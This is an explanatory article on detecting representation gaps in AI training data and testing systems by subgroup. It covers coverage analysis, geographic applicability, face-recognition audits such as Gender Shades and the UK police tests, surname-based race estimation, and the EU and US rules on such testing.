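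The analyst chooses attributes, such as race and location, and lists the values each can take. A pattern fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the rest open, so "Black" and "rural and Black" are both patterns. The analyst then counts the records that match each pattern. A pattern with fewer matching records than the minimum is uncovered.

The next table applies a minimum of 30 to an invented set of 1,000 loan records.

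| Pattern | Records | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | Yes |
| Urban | 880 | Yes |
| Rural | 120 | Yes |
| White | 810 | Yes |
| Black | 190 | Yes |
| Urban and White | 700 | Yes |
| Urban and Black | 180 | Yes |
| Rural and White | 110 | Yes |
| Rural and Black | 10 | No |

Someone who checked race and location separately would find no gap. "Rural and Black" is a maximal uncovered pattern, meaning that it is uncovered but every more general version of it ("rural", "Black" and "everyone") is covered. If the lender also recorded home ownership, "rural, Black and renting" would also be uncovered, since it can't match more than ten records. Listing it would add no information, so the analysis includes only the maximal patterns.

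To close the gap, the lender needs 20 more rural Black borrowers. Only one record in 100 is from this group, so finding them by chance would take about 2,000 more records from the same source. If a dataset has many gaps, a single new record can help fill several, and Asudeh and colleagues also provide a method for choosing a small set of records to collect.

### Searching through millions of patterns

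The number of patterns grows quickly with the number of attributes, because a pattern can set each attribute to any of its values or leave it unspecified. Two attributes with two values each give 3 × 3 = 9 patterns, and three give 27. Ten attributes with five values each give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

Adding a condition to a pattern can never increase the number of matching records, so an analyst doesn't have to check every pattern. A top-down search starts with everyone and adds one condition at a time. When it reaches an uncovered pattern, meaning one with too few matching records, it can skip all the more specific versions because they must be uncovered too. This search is fastest when the gaps are broad.

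A bottom-up search starts with the most specific combinations and adds their counts to get the counts for broader groups. In the loan example, 110 rural White borrowers and 10 rural Black borrowers make 120 rural borrowers. When the search reaches a covered pattern, it can skip everything more general, so it is fastest when the gaps are narrow. Asudeh and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called DeepDiver. It adds conditions until it finds an uncovered pattern, removes conditions until it reaches a maximal uncovered pattern, and then rules out every pattern more general or more specific than that one.

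All three methods took less than two minutes on a million Airbnb listings with up to 17 attributes. DeepDiver handled 35 attributes in about ten seconds when it searched only for gaps defined by one or two of them. These gaps usually matter most because they affect more people.

No method can be fast for every dataset, because the list of gaps can be very long. Asudeh and colleagues prove this with an artificial dataset. In a version with 20 records and 20 yes-or-no attributes, each record has one "yes", always for a different attribute. If a pattern needs at least 11 matching records to be covered, any single "yes" is a maximal uncovered pattern, and so is any combination of ten "no" answers. The dataset therefore has 184,776 gaps.

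Asudeh and colleagues also analysed COMPAS, criminal records on 6,889 people that the news organisation ProPublica published after investigating a tool for predicting reoffending. Sex, age group, race and marital status produce 600 possible patterns. With a minimum of ten records per pattern, each attribute value was covered on its own, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of them defined by two attributes. For example, the data included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended multiple times.

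To find out whether a gap affected predictions, the researchers set aside 20 of the 100 Hispanic women in the data for testing. They then trained models on everyone who was not a Hispanic woman, plus 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the remaining Hispanic women. The model trained without any Hispanic women was right about fewer than half of the test women. Accuracy for the test women improved as more were added to the training data, and the gains slowed at around 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout, so it did not reveal the problem. Each test case changes the group's accuracy by five percentage points, which makes the exact curve unreliable, but the experiment satisfies the working test for a representation gap.

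### How much a low count matters

The minimum largely determines what a coverage analysis finds. The invented loan data have no gaps with a minimum of 10 but two with a minimum of 200, because Black borrowers and rural borrowers both fall short. A common rule of thumb is 30, and Asudeh and colleagues cite a textbook that recommends 20 to 50 for each minor subgroup.

Thirty borrowers from a group may be far too few for predicting default. If 10% of the group defaults, 30 borrowers will include about three defaulters, and a lender would need about 300 borrowers to get 30 defaulters. A standard coverage analysis doesn't count outcomes, so it would miss this shortage.

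Low coverage also does more harm in some parts of a dataset than in others. Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to classify points as inside or outside the outline of a cat. When the researchers removed the training points around one ear, the models misclassified 54% of the points inside the cat in that area, compared with less than 5% overall. Removing points from an area that didn't help define the outline made a difference of only about 4%. In lending, records of applicants close to the cutoff probably matter more than records of applicants whom any model would approve.

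A dataset can also have enough rows for every recorded pattern and still have a representation gap. If the lender hadn't recorded location, the ten rural Black borrowers would be counted only as part of the 190 Black borrowers, and every remaining pattern would be covered. Coverage analysis counts rows but doesn't measure how much information each one contains, so it also wouldn't flag a dataset with thousands of thin credit files, such as Blattner and Nelson's.

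### Age, income and other continuous values

To apply coverage analysis to age, an analyst has to divide people into age groups. If one group ends at 35, people aged 35 and 36 fall into different groups, and moving the boundary can create or remove a gap.

In *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021) measured coverage by distance instead of by group. They rescaled each attribute to run from 0 to 1 and treated a person as covered if the dataset contained enough records within a chosen distance of that person.

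Suppose ages run from 20 to 70, incomes run from zero to $200,000, and the chosen distance is 0.1. A past borrower can then differ from the applicant by up to five years if their incomes are equal, or by up to $20,000 if their ages are equal. For an applicant aged 60 who earns $40,000, a borrower aged 63 who earns $52,000 is close enough, at a distance of 0.085, but a borrower aged 64 who earns $56,000 is too far away, at 0.113. If only 12 past borrowers are close enough and the minimum is 30, the lender has reason to distrust the model's prediction for this applicant.

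The lender can run this check on each new applicant as well as on the whole dataset. With two attributes, it can map the uncovered region exactly. With many, an exact map is impractical, so the lender estimates the region by checking random points. The result still depends on arbitrary choices, such as the range of the income scale. If the scale ran to $400,000, a distance of 0.1 would allow a difference of $40,000, and more applicants would seem to be covered.

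### Images and text

A photograph has no columns for age or race. One way to find gaps in a set of photographs is to use a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists, and then measure the distances between the lists. The image-checking software DataEval calculates how large a region around each image has to be to contain 30 images, and flags the images whose regions are unusually large.

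If a user sets the method to flag the most isolated 1% of images, it will flag 1% of any dataset, however good. It can't flag a group with no images, because it measures distances only from images in the dataset. The distances may also reflect backgrounds or lighting instead of the people in the pictures.

An analyst can also label people automatically and count the labels, but labelling errors can hide the gaps the analyst is looking for. *Coverage-based Data-centric Approaches for Responsible and Trustworthy AI*, by Shahbazi, Erfanian and Asudeh, reports tests of DeepFace, a face-analysis program, on two sets of 3,000 photographs. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and precision reported in the paper.

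| Women and men in the set | Overall accuracy | Faces labelled as women | Correct labels among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 2,800 | 93.6% | 173 | 90 |
| 20 and 2,980 | 96.5% | 100 | 8 |

The software mislabelled about 3% of the men in both sets as women. In the second set, those mistakes far outnumbered the women it identified correctly. An analyst who required at least 30 women would count 100 and see no problem, although the set contained only 20. Checking overall accuracy would falsely reassure the analyst, because it was higher in this set.

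An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the count. In the first set, DeepFace recognized 45% of the women and mislabelled 3% of the men. If those rates also held in the second set, 100 faces labelled as women would imply about 26 actual women, which is close to the true number and below the minimum. The correction fails if the software makes mistakes at different rates on the new images, so someone has to check a sample of them by hand.

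People can label the images instead, but labeling them one at a time is expensive. Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023), in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, reduce the cost by asking whether a set of images contains at least one woman, for example. If not, they rule out the entire set. If so, they divide it in half and ask again. With 3,000 photographs in sets of 50, finding 20 women would take at most about 300 questions instead of 3,000. For a well-represented group, the search can stop once it has found the minimum number. Proving that a group is too small takes longer because the unchecked images might still contain enough of its members.

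Newer software can label far larger collections. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used training collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They had three models label a sample of the people shown, kept the labels on which all three agreed, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier then labelled about 200 million people by apparent gender and by apparent race or ethnicity, with "unclear" as a possible label.

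The classifier labelled about 28% of the people as White, roughly four times as many as it labelled Black, the next largest group. It labelled more than half "unclear" because it found no clear indication of their race or ethnicity. This option avoids many forced guesses, but the people labelled "unclear" may differ from the rest. When Girrbach and colleagues accepted only the classifier's more confident labels, the White share of the labelled people rose further.

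The classifier was 87.4% accurate on race and ethnicity, but the three models had also agreed on the test images, so these were probably easier than most. On another 648 images, two people labelled everyone by hand. The classifier agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, scoring 0.64 compared with 0.65 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect. Better software therefore can't fully solve the problem, because people disagree about what they see, and neither they nor the software has information about how the person in the picture identifies.

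A count also can't show how a dataset portrays a group. Among images with crime-related words in their captions, the share of Middle Eastern people was about three times their share in the whole collection. Differences in how often men and women appeared with particular words explained 60% to 70% of the variation in gender bias in models trained on LAION-400M or similar data. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the relevant images showed non-White people.

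Text is harder to count by group, because a passage about a group may not be written by one of its members. Counting place names can help, but "Birmingham" could be in Alabama or England, and people often don't name their own district when they write to a local courier. Captions are a similarly limited guide to pictures, since many don't describe the people shown. An analyst can also convert passages into lists of numbers and look for passages whose numbers are far from the others. As with images, this method can't detect what is missing entirely, such as a dialect that never appears in the dataset.

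### Places unlike those in the training data

For geographic data, the simplest check is to divide a map into squares and count the training examples in each. Empty squares are gaps in the data, but a model may still work there if conditions resemble those in places with examples. It may also fail close to a well-surveyed town if conditions differ, for example in a village on a steep hillside.

In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) measured how similar a place's conditions are to those in the training data, instead of how close the place is on the map to where the data came from. They were concerned with environmental maps, such as a global map of soil worms that included predictions for central Africa although no training data came from there. The same check can be used for models that predict wealth from satellite images.

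Meyer and Pebesma's dissimilarity index puts the model's inputs for a new place, such as rainfall or night-time light, on a common scale and gives more weight to those the model relies on heavily. It then divides the distance between these inputs and those of the most similar training example by the average distance between training examples. In their illustration, these distances are 2.46 and 2.29, so the index is 1.07. An index of 0 means that the place has the same inputs as a training example.

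To set a threshold for the index, they calculated it for the training examples, comparing each with examples from other parts of the data. Their first version used the 95th percentile of these values. *waywiser* (2023), which describes a software package for testing geographic models, gives a later rule that sets the threshold at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and a place with an index of 1.07 is outside the "area of applicability".

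Meyer and Pebesma tested the 95th-percentile rule in 972 simulations in which they knew the true value everywhere in Europe. Inside the area of applicability, the model's error was about the same as the estimate from its own tests, and outside it was considerably higher. They also showed that a common measure of a model's uncertainty, how much the predictions of many small models differ, can miss the problem. Those predictions can all be similar even for a place unlike any in the training data.

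The index considers only the nearest example, so a single unusual village in the training data can make hundreds of others look well represented. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) added a count of the training examples similar enough to fall within the threshold in *Estimation of local training data point densities*. If two districts both have an index of 0.4, but one has 40 similar examples and the other has one, a prediction for the second is much less trustworthy. The current version of Meyer's software can report both measures, according to its manual on R-universe (2026).

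Neither measure can detect a change in what the inputs mean. If metal roofs are a sign of wealth in one region and of poverty in another, the two regions can have identical inputs, and the index will be close to zero even though the predictions are wrong.

### Why random tests overstate accuracy

Developers usually test a model on randomly chosen examples that they left out of the training data. With geographic data, these examples often have close neighbours in the training data, and neighbouring places tend to be alike. The test then measures how well the model predicts for places near those it was trained on, which may be much easier than predicting for a new area.

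Suppose a researcher surveys the wealth of 20 households in each of 50 villages. Three-quarters of the variation is between villages, and one-quarter is between households in the same village. If the researcher tests a model on a random fifth of the households, each test household will have about 16 neighbours from its village in the training data. A model that averages those neighbours' wealth will explain about 73% of the variation. In a village that nobody surveyed, the model has no neighbours to average, and guessing the overall average explains none of the variation.

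Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, used an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to demonstrate the problem. Earlier maps of total forest mass had disagreed strongly with each other, even though the models behind them had tested well. Ploton and colleagues trained a model in the usual way and found that it predicted poorly once their tests accounted for the resemblance between nearby sites.

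Aiken and colleagues also chose their test areas at random, so satellite poverty maps may be less accurate in districts far from any surveyed area than they were in those tests. Aid agencies often need maps most in these districts.

A common remedy is spatial cross-validation, in which a developer repeatedly trains a model on all regions but one and tests it on the one left out. *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021) argues that this method has no theoretical basis, but accepts that ordinary tests on randomly held-out data fail when the data are clustered. If most of the people a service will reach live near surveyed places, leaving out whole regions makes the model look worse than it will be in use.

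The paper recommends testing on a new random sample of places from the whole area the map covers. In the village example, if 60% of the households the service will reach live in surveyed villages, about 60% of the sample will too, and the result will reflect the model's accuracy for the whole population. R-bloggers' *Rethinking Validation for Spatial Machine Learning* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, likewise recommends matching the test to the actual prediction task. A new sample is expensive because someone has to collect data in the remote places that earlier surveys left out.

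### Documenting a dataset

Much of this checking would be easier if datasets came with a description of who is in them. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard list of questions for the people who create a dataset, such as why and how they collected it and which groups it includes. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish suggest adding uncovered patterns to a dataset's "nutritional label". For the invented loan data, such a label would show a lender that only ten of the borrowers were both rural and Black.

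There is little evidence about how people use such documents, including whether better documentation leads developers to fill gaps or avoid unsuitable datasets. A 2024 review by Wang and colleagues, cited in *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (Subramanian and Jain, 2026), found that most public geographic datasets lack adequate information about their origin, purpose and the consent of the people in them. Subramanian and Jain describe several proposals for tracing data from collection to disposal, but know of no test of them all together in a working geographic AI system.

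A dataset's documentation can also become inaccurate over time. LAION-400M contains links to images rather than the images themselves, and links break. In September 2022, Girrbach and colleagues could retrieve only 90.7% of the original collection. If websites in some countries disappear faster than others, copies downloaded in different years will have different gaps, and the original documentation will not describe either copy accurately.

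Documentation can record only the omissions its writers know about. A datasheet for the sample behind the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2015 estimate of credit invisibles could have described how the agency drew the sample, which might have helped an outsider find the error sooner. But it could not have listed the kinds of credit record that were missing, because nobody had noticed the gap.

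## Finding gaps by testing a system in use

Nobody can document a gap in the data they haven't noticed, but it may still cause errors once people use the system. In disaggregated testing, a tester runs the system on cases with known answers and reports the error rate for each subgroup as well as for everyone. The tester doesn't need access to the training data. The best-known examples involve software that analyses faces, because outsiders can buy access to it and check its answers. The same method works for an address finder or a lender's model, although a lender knows whether a loan was repaid only for people it approved.

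### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that label a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They first examined two existing test sets, Adience and IJB-A. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2% of Adience and 79.6% of IJB-A, although IJB-A's creators had aimed for geographic diversity. Only about 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women.

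Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and average skin colour differs widely between the African and European countries. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of six skin types on a standard medical scale, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". They used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and people in the same category can look very different. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set.

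| Error rate | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall error rate depends on who is in the test set. If Buolamwini and Gebru's test set had matched the mix of people in IJB-A, with 4.4% darker-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men, IBM's overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12%, even though its error rate for darker-skinned women would have been the same.

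Reporting results separately by skin type and by sex can also hide a problem. Face++ mislabelled 16.5% of darker-skinned people overall, but less than 1% of the men and more than 34% of the women.

The portraits from some African parliaments were of lower quality than the European ones, which could have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed South Africa separately, because its portraits were consistent and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women. So image quality doesn't fully explain the disparity, although the South African set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

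Buolamwini and Gebru thought that skin colour might not fully explain the disparity. Darker-skinned women may also have had face shapes, or ways of presenting themselves as women, that were uncommon in the training data. The companies had not disclosed what data they used, so the audit could not establish the cause of the disparity it found.

### The repeat audit

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. Error rates had fallen overall, and by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served subgroups had fallen from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM.

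Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's service mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5%. This suggests that being named in the first audit pushed companies to act, but it does not prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's earlier versions on the same faces.

Better training data may have produced much of the improvement. Microsoft attributed the original errors to an industry-wide problem with training data. But according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*, the company expanded its training data, revised its test data and improved the classifier in the same release. Microsoft could have applied the working test for a representation gap by training its old classifier on the new data, but an outsider who saw only the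 two finished versions could not.

Results also depend on which cases are counted. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM counted only the answers its system gave with at least 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer but left out faces that a service failed to detect. Leaving out undetected faces makes a group's results look better than they are if the service misses more faces in that group. A delivery firm would have the same problem if it measured address errors only among parcels that its software could route.

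### How things stood in 2025 and 2026

UK police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million photographs taken in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports an official test of the software the forces used. The laboratory searched for photographs of 401 volunteers among about 180,000 custody images, which were divided equally between women and men and between Asian, Black and White people.

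The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and the user can set a cutoff below which it returns nothing. When a volunteer's photograph was not in the database, any match was false. At a cutoff of 0.8, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

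At a cutoff of 0.9, the software made no false matches but missed more people who were in the database. It found 98% of Asian people, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people. The size of a disparity, and even which group gets the best results, therefore depends on the cutoff and on which kind of error the tester counts.

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased. The forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Their lobbying helped to keep the bias in place, whatever first caused it.

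Missing training data is a plausible cause of the false matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page by the US government's standards institute, explains that false matches can become more common for groups under-represented in the training images. Failures to recognize someone depend more on poor photographs, and the volunteers' photographs were generally good, so image quality is an unlikely explanation for the false matches. But the software was also out of date. Biometric Update reported that the maker's newer algorithms had performed better in NIST's tests. Those algorithms may have better designs as well as more varied training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

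Progress since then has been uneven. In 2019 NIST found that false-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. The Home Office says it has bought a replacement algorithm that police can use at settings with no significant demographic differences. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* describes a different system, which searches live video. Its group differences were not statistically significant at two of the three settings tested. However, Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reported that gaps remained in NIST's September results. In November, police inspectors found that the UK's software for searching custody images was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police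 Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relied on a Guardian report.

### How a small test set hides a gap

A subgroup's measured error rate varies by chance, and it varies more when the test includes few of its members. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the error rate and n is the number of test cases. With an error rate of 10%, 50 cases give a margin of about 8 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%. With 5,000 cases, the margin is about 0.8 points.

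Suppose a delivery firm's address finder is wrong about 10% of city addresses and 20% of rural ones, and the firm tests it on 5,000 city addresses and 50 rural ones. If rural addresses were no harder than city ones, the firm would expect five rural errors, and it would need at least ten to count as evidence of a gap at the conventional 5% significance level. With a true rural error rate of 20%, there is a 44% chance that the test will produce fewer than ten rural errors. The firm would then report no significant difference, even though its software fails twice as often on rural addresses.

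Testers need far more data to find smaller gaps. A tester needs about 680 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 10% and 15%. A random sample of 10,000 customers would include only about 100 people from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Testers usually need to over-sample small groups, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, and reweight the results if they also want an overall error rate.

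Repeated tests on the same few people provide less information than the same number of tests on different people. The National Physical Laboratory's figure of 9.9% for Black women came from roughly 590 searches but only 60 women. If every search were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.4 points. If a woman's photographs always produced the same result, the laboratory would in effect have only 60 cases, and the margin would be about 7.6 points. The true margin is somewhere between the two. Likewise, ten parcels sent to one house are weaker evidence about a district than one parcel sent to each of ten houses.

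A test that finds no errors for a group doesn't prove that the system makes none. Even if the 590 searches were independent, finding no false matches would be compatible with a true false match rate of up to 0.5%. The police database is also about a hundred times as large as the one in the test, which gives each search more chances to find someone who merely looks similar.

### Searching for groups nobody named

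Disaggregated testing can find problems only in the groups a tester thinks to compare. A lender that tests by race and by region may miss a failure among recent immigrants with one credit card. To find such groups, a developer can look for patterns in the system's errors.

The developer records whether the system was right or wrong in each test case, then trains a small model to predict the errors from the details recorded for each case. A decision tree is a common choice because people can read its results. It might first divide addresses into urban and rural, then divide the rural ones by whether they have a house number, and show that errors are concentrated among rural addresses without one. For photographs, the developer can group images that the system represents in similar ways, calculate the error rate for each group and look for what the images in the worst groups have in common.

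Like the dataset checks in the previous section, the search can't find a group that is missing from the data or that can't be identified from the recorded details.

Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 100 subgroups that a system serves equally well, each at the conventional 5% significance level, about five will appear to differ by chance. These chance differences can be large. If 100 non-overlapping subgroups each have 50 cases and a true error rate of 10%, there is about a 61% chance that at least one will have an observed error rate of 22% or more.

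One remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each comparison by dividing the 5% standard by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05% for 100 subgroups. In the address example, the firm would then need at least 14 errors among 50 rural addresses, rather than 10. But this makes real problems harder to find. Here, the chance of detecting a true error rate of 20% falls from 56% to 11%. The National Physical Laboratory described the same trade-off and decided that its evaluation did not need a stricter standard.

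A better approach, if the developer has the resources, is to use the search only to suggest groups and then test them on new cases. If the search suggests that the address finder fails in one district, the developer can check 500 more addresses there. A false alarm will usually disappear in the new results. If the gap remains, those results will give a fairer estimate of its size. The original estimate tends to be too high because the developer chose the district for its bad result.

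### Estimating race from a name and an address

US lenders must collect data on applicants' race for most mortgages, but the rules generally forbid them to ask about it for other loans. Investigators often estimate it, as Blattner and Nelson did for their credit records. The most common method uses a person's surname and address together. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department used it in a $98 million case against the car lender Ally in 2013.

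The investigator starts with the racial make-up of everyone in the country with the applicant's surname, then updates it with the applicant's address using Bayes' rule. Suppose people with that surname are split evenly between groups A and B, and the applicant's area contains 0.04% of group A's national population and 0.01% of group B's. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its percentage in the area gives 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 for group A and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for group B. The probability that the applicant belongs to group A is therefore 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005), or 80%.

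The calculation uses each group's national distribution instead of the area's racial make-up because the surname figures already reflect the groups' sizes. If A makes up 12% of the country and B 60%, A would account for about 44% of the two groups' residents in this area. But a much larger share of A than of B has the applicant's surname, which raises the probability that the applicant belongs to A to 80%.

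The method assumes that, within a racial group, people with different surnames are equally likely to live in any given area. It also works better for some groups than others. Many Hispanic and Asian surnames are distinctive in the United States, but Black and White Americans share many surnames, so their estimates depend heavily on address. Estimates are least certain for people in mixed neighbourhoods, and surnames acquired through marriage can also cause errors.

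Random mistakes in classifying people by race make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60% of 1,000 Black applicants and 80% of 1,000 White applicants, and the method misclassifies a random fifth of each group as the other. The measured approval rates will be 64% and 76%, so a true gap of 20 percentage points will appear to be 12.

Errors in estimating applicants' race can make a racial gap in approvals look larger than it is if those errors depend on where people live. Suppose an investigator counts people as Black only if their estimated probability of being Black is high, and counts everyone else as White. Of 1,000 Black applicants, 500 live in a mostly Black district, where the lender approves 50% of them, and 500 live in mixed areas, where it approves 70%. The lender also approves 80% of 4,500 White applicants. The true approval rates are therefore 60% for Black applicants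 and 80% for White applicants, a gap of 20 points. If the investigator identifies only the Black applicants in the mostly Black district and counts the other 500 as White, the measured rates will be 50% and 79%, a gap of 29 points.

An investigator can avoid the cutoff by counting each person partly in each group, so that someone with an 80% probability of being in one group counts as 0.8 of a member of that group and 0.2 of a member of the other. This works well if service depends only on place, because neighbours of different races are treated alike. It can fail for lending. Suppose everyone in an area has the same surname and a 50% chance of being Black, and the lender approves 60% of the Black applicants and 80% of the White ones. Each applicant counts equally in both groups, so the measured gap is zero. The method is therefore better suited to studying gaps in maps and delivery than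 to studying differences between neighbours' credit files.

### Working out whether missing data is the cause

Suppose the delivery firm now has a large enough test set and finds that its address finder gets 8% of city addresses and 20% of rural ones wrong. It trained the software on 50,000 city addresses but only 1,000 rural ones. The shortage of rural data is a plausible cause of the higher rural error rate, and the firm can test whether it is.

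The easiest check, described earlier, is to train the software with 250, 500 and all 1,000 rural addresses and plot the rural error rate. The firm should repeat each step with different random samples to reduce the effect of chance. More addresses will probably help if the error rate is still falling, for example from 34% to 26% to 20%, but probably not if it has levelled off near 20%.

The firm can then collect 1,000 more rural addresses and retrain the software without changing anything else. As a comparison, it should separately retrain the original software with 1,000 extra city addresses instead. If the rural error rate falls to 15% with the rural addresses but stays at 20% with the city ones, the shortage of rural data accounts for at least five of the original 12 points.

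Training a separate model for each group can also help explain a gap in error rates. Suppose a model trained only on the 2,000 rural addresses is wrong 15% of the time, and one trained on only 2,000 city addresses is wrong 14% of the time. The error rates are almost the same when the groups have equal amounts of data, so the scarcity of rural data explains most of the gap. Blattner and Nelson found the opposite for credit scores, where cutting the non-minority sample to the size of the minority one made little difference. If the rural model had instead done much better than the shared one, the shared model would have been applying city patterns to rural addresses, so the firm could have improved its service without new data.

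Before buying much data, the firm should look for explicit rules that exclude areas, such as the postcode blocks in Paraisópolis. A confidence cutoff can have a similar effect if the software doesn't route deliveries to addresses that score below it and most of those addresses are rural.

The firm also needs to check the outcomes it treats as correct answers. If couriers leave rural parcels at a shop and record them as delivered to the house, software trained on more of these records will still repeat the mistake. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a real case like the engineer's model of job candidates. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to imitate its past admissions decisions, and the program reproduced their bias against women and applicants from immigrant backgrounds. Zuiderveen Borgesius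 also warns of groups that appear too often in the data. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than others with the same amount of crime, their records will make it look more dangerous.

Groups may also differ in the outcome itself, as when one group of borrowers defaults more often. A lender can check for this by comparing default rates across groups among people with the same predicted risk. If one group defaults more often, but no more often than the model predicted, its higher default rate is not evidence of a gap in the data.

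Outsiders can do only some of this work. They can test a service that is open to the public, place identical orders to two addresses, map a delivery area or compare a map with the ground. They usually can't retrain the system or inspect its training data and internal rules. Researchers can train a similar model on public data, but this shows only what might have happened inside the company. A regulator or court that can demand records, or an auditor whom the company lets in, can do much more.

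### Who must test, and who may

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act governs the data used to develop AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Developers must use data that are "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also account for the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. Developers must identify relevant gaps and work out how to address them. A company that trained a credit model on borrowers in Paris would therefore need to consider whether the data were adequate for rural Romania.

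The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness and systems that dispatch emergency services, but not ordinary retail delivery or building maps. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU's digital omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The Act also lets developers, under strict conditions, use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, so they may not have to estimate ethnic origin.

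The UK government plans an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The watchdog would not cover lenders or delivery firms.

US regulators, by contrast, have moved away from checking lenders for disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, including under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In July, the regulator of national banks told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then proposed amending Regulation B, which implements the Act, in November 2025 and finalized the change in 2026. The Bureau now holds that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. Treating applicants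 differently because of race remains illegal, including through a proxy chosen for that purpose. Lenders may still collect data on applicants' race to test their own compliance voluntarily.

Supporters of the changes argue that the Act bans discrimination against applicants and does not mention statistical effects. They also argue that fear of lawsuits leads lenders to manage their results by race, which is itself unequal treatment, and to abandon accurate predictors of default. Errors in estimating race give them another argument, because a lender could face a claim over a disparity partly caused by the estimation method.

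Opponents reply that Congress knew about disparate-impact claims in employment when it strengthened the Act in the 1970s, and that regulators accepted such claims in lending for decades. They also argue that intent is hard to prove when a model makes the decision, and that lenders who face no liability have less reason to look for a fairer model that works equally well.

For representation gaps, the opponents have the stronger practical case. An omission can cause harm without anyone intending it, so a ban on intentional discrimination will seldom cover it. A lender has a commercial reason to find good borrowers it wrongly refuses, but it may not know it is losing them because it doesn't see how they would have repaid.

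Lenders still have some legal reasons to test under the order and the amended regulation. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers mortgages. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations, including that it had failed to test its lending models for disparate impact.
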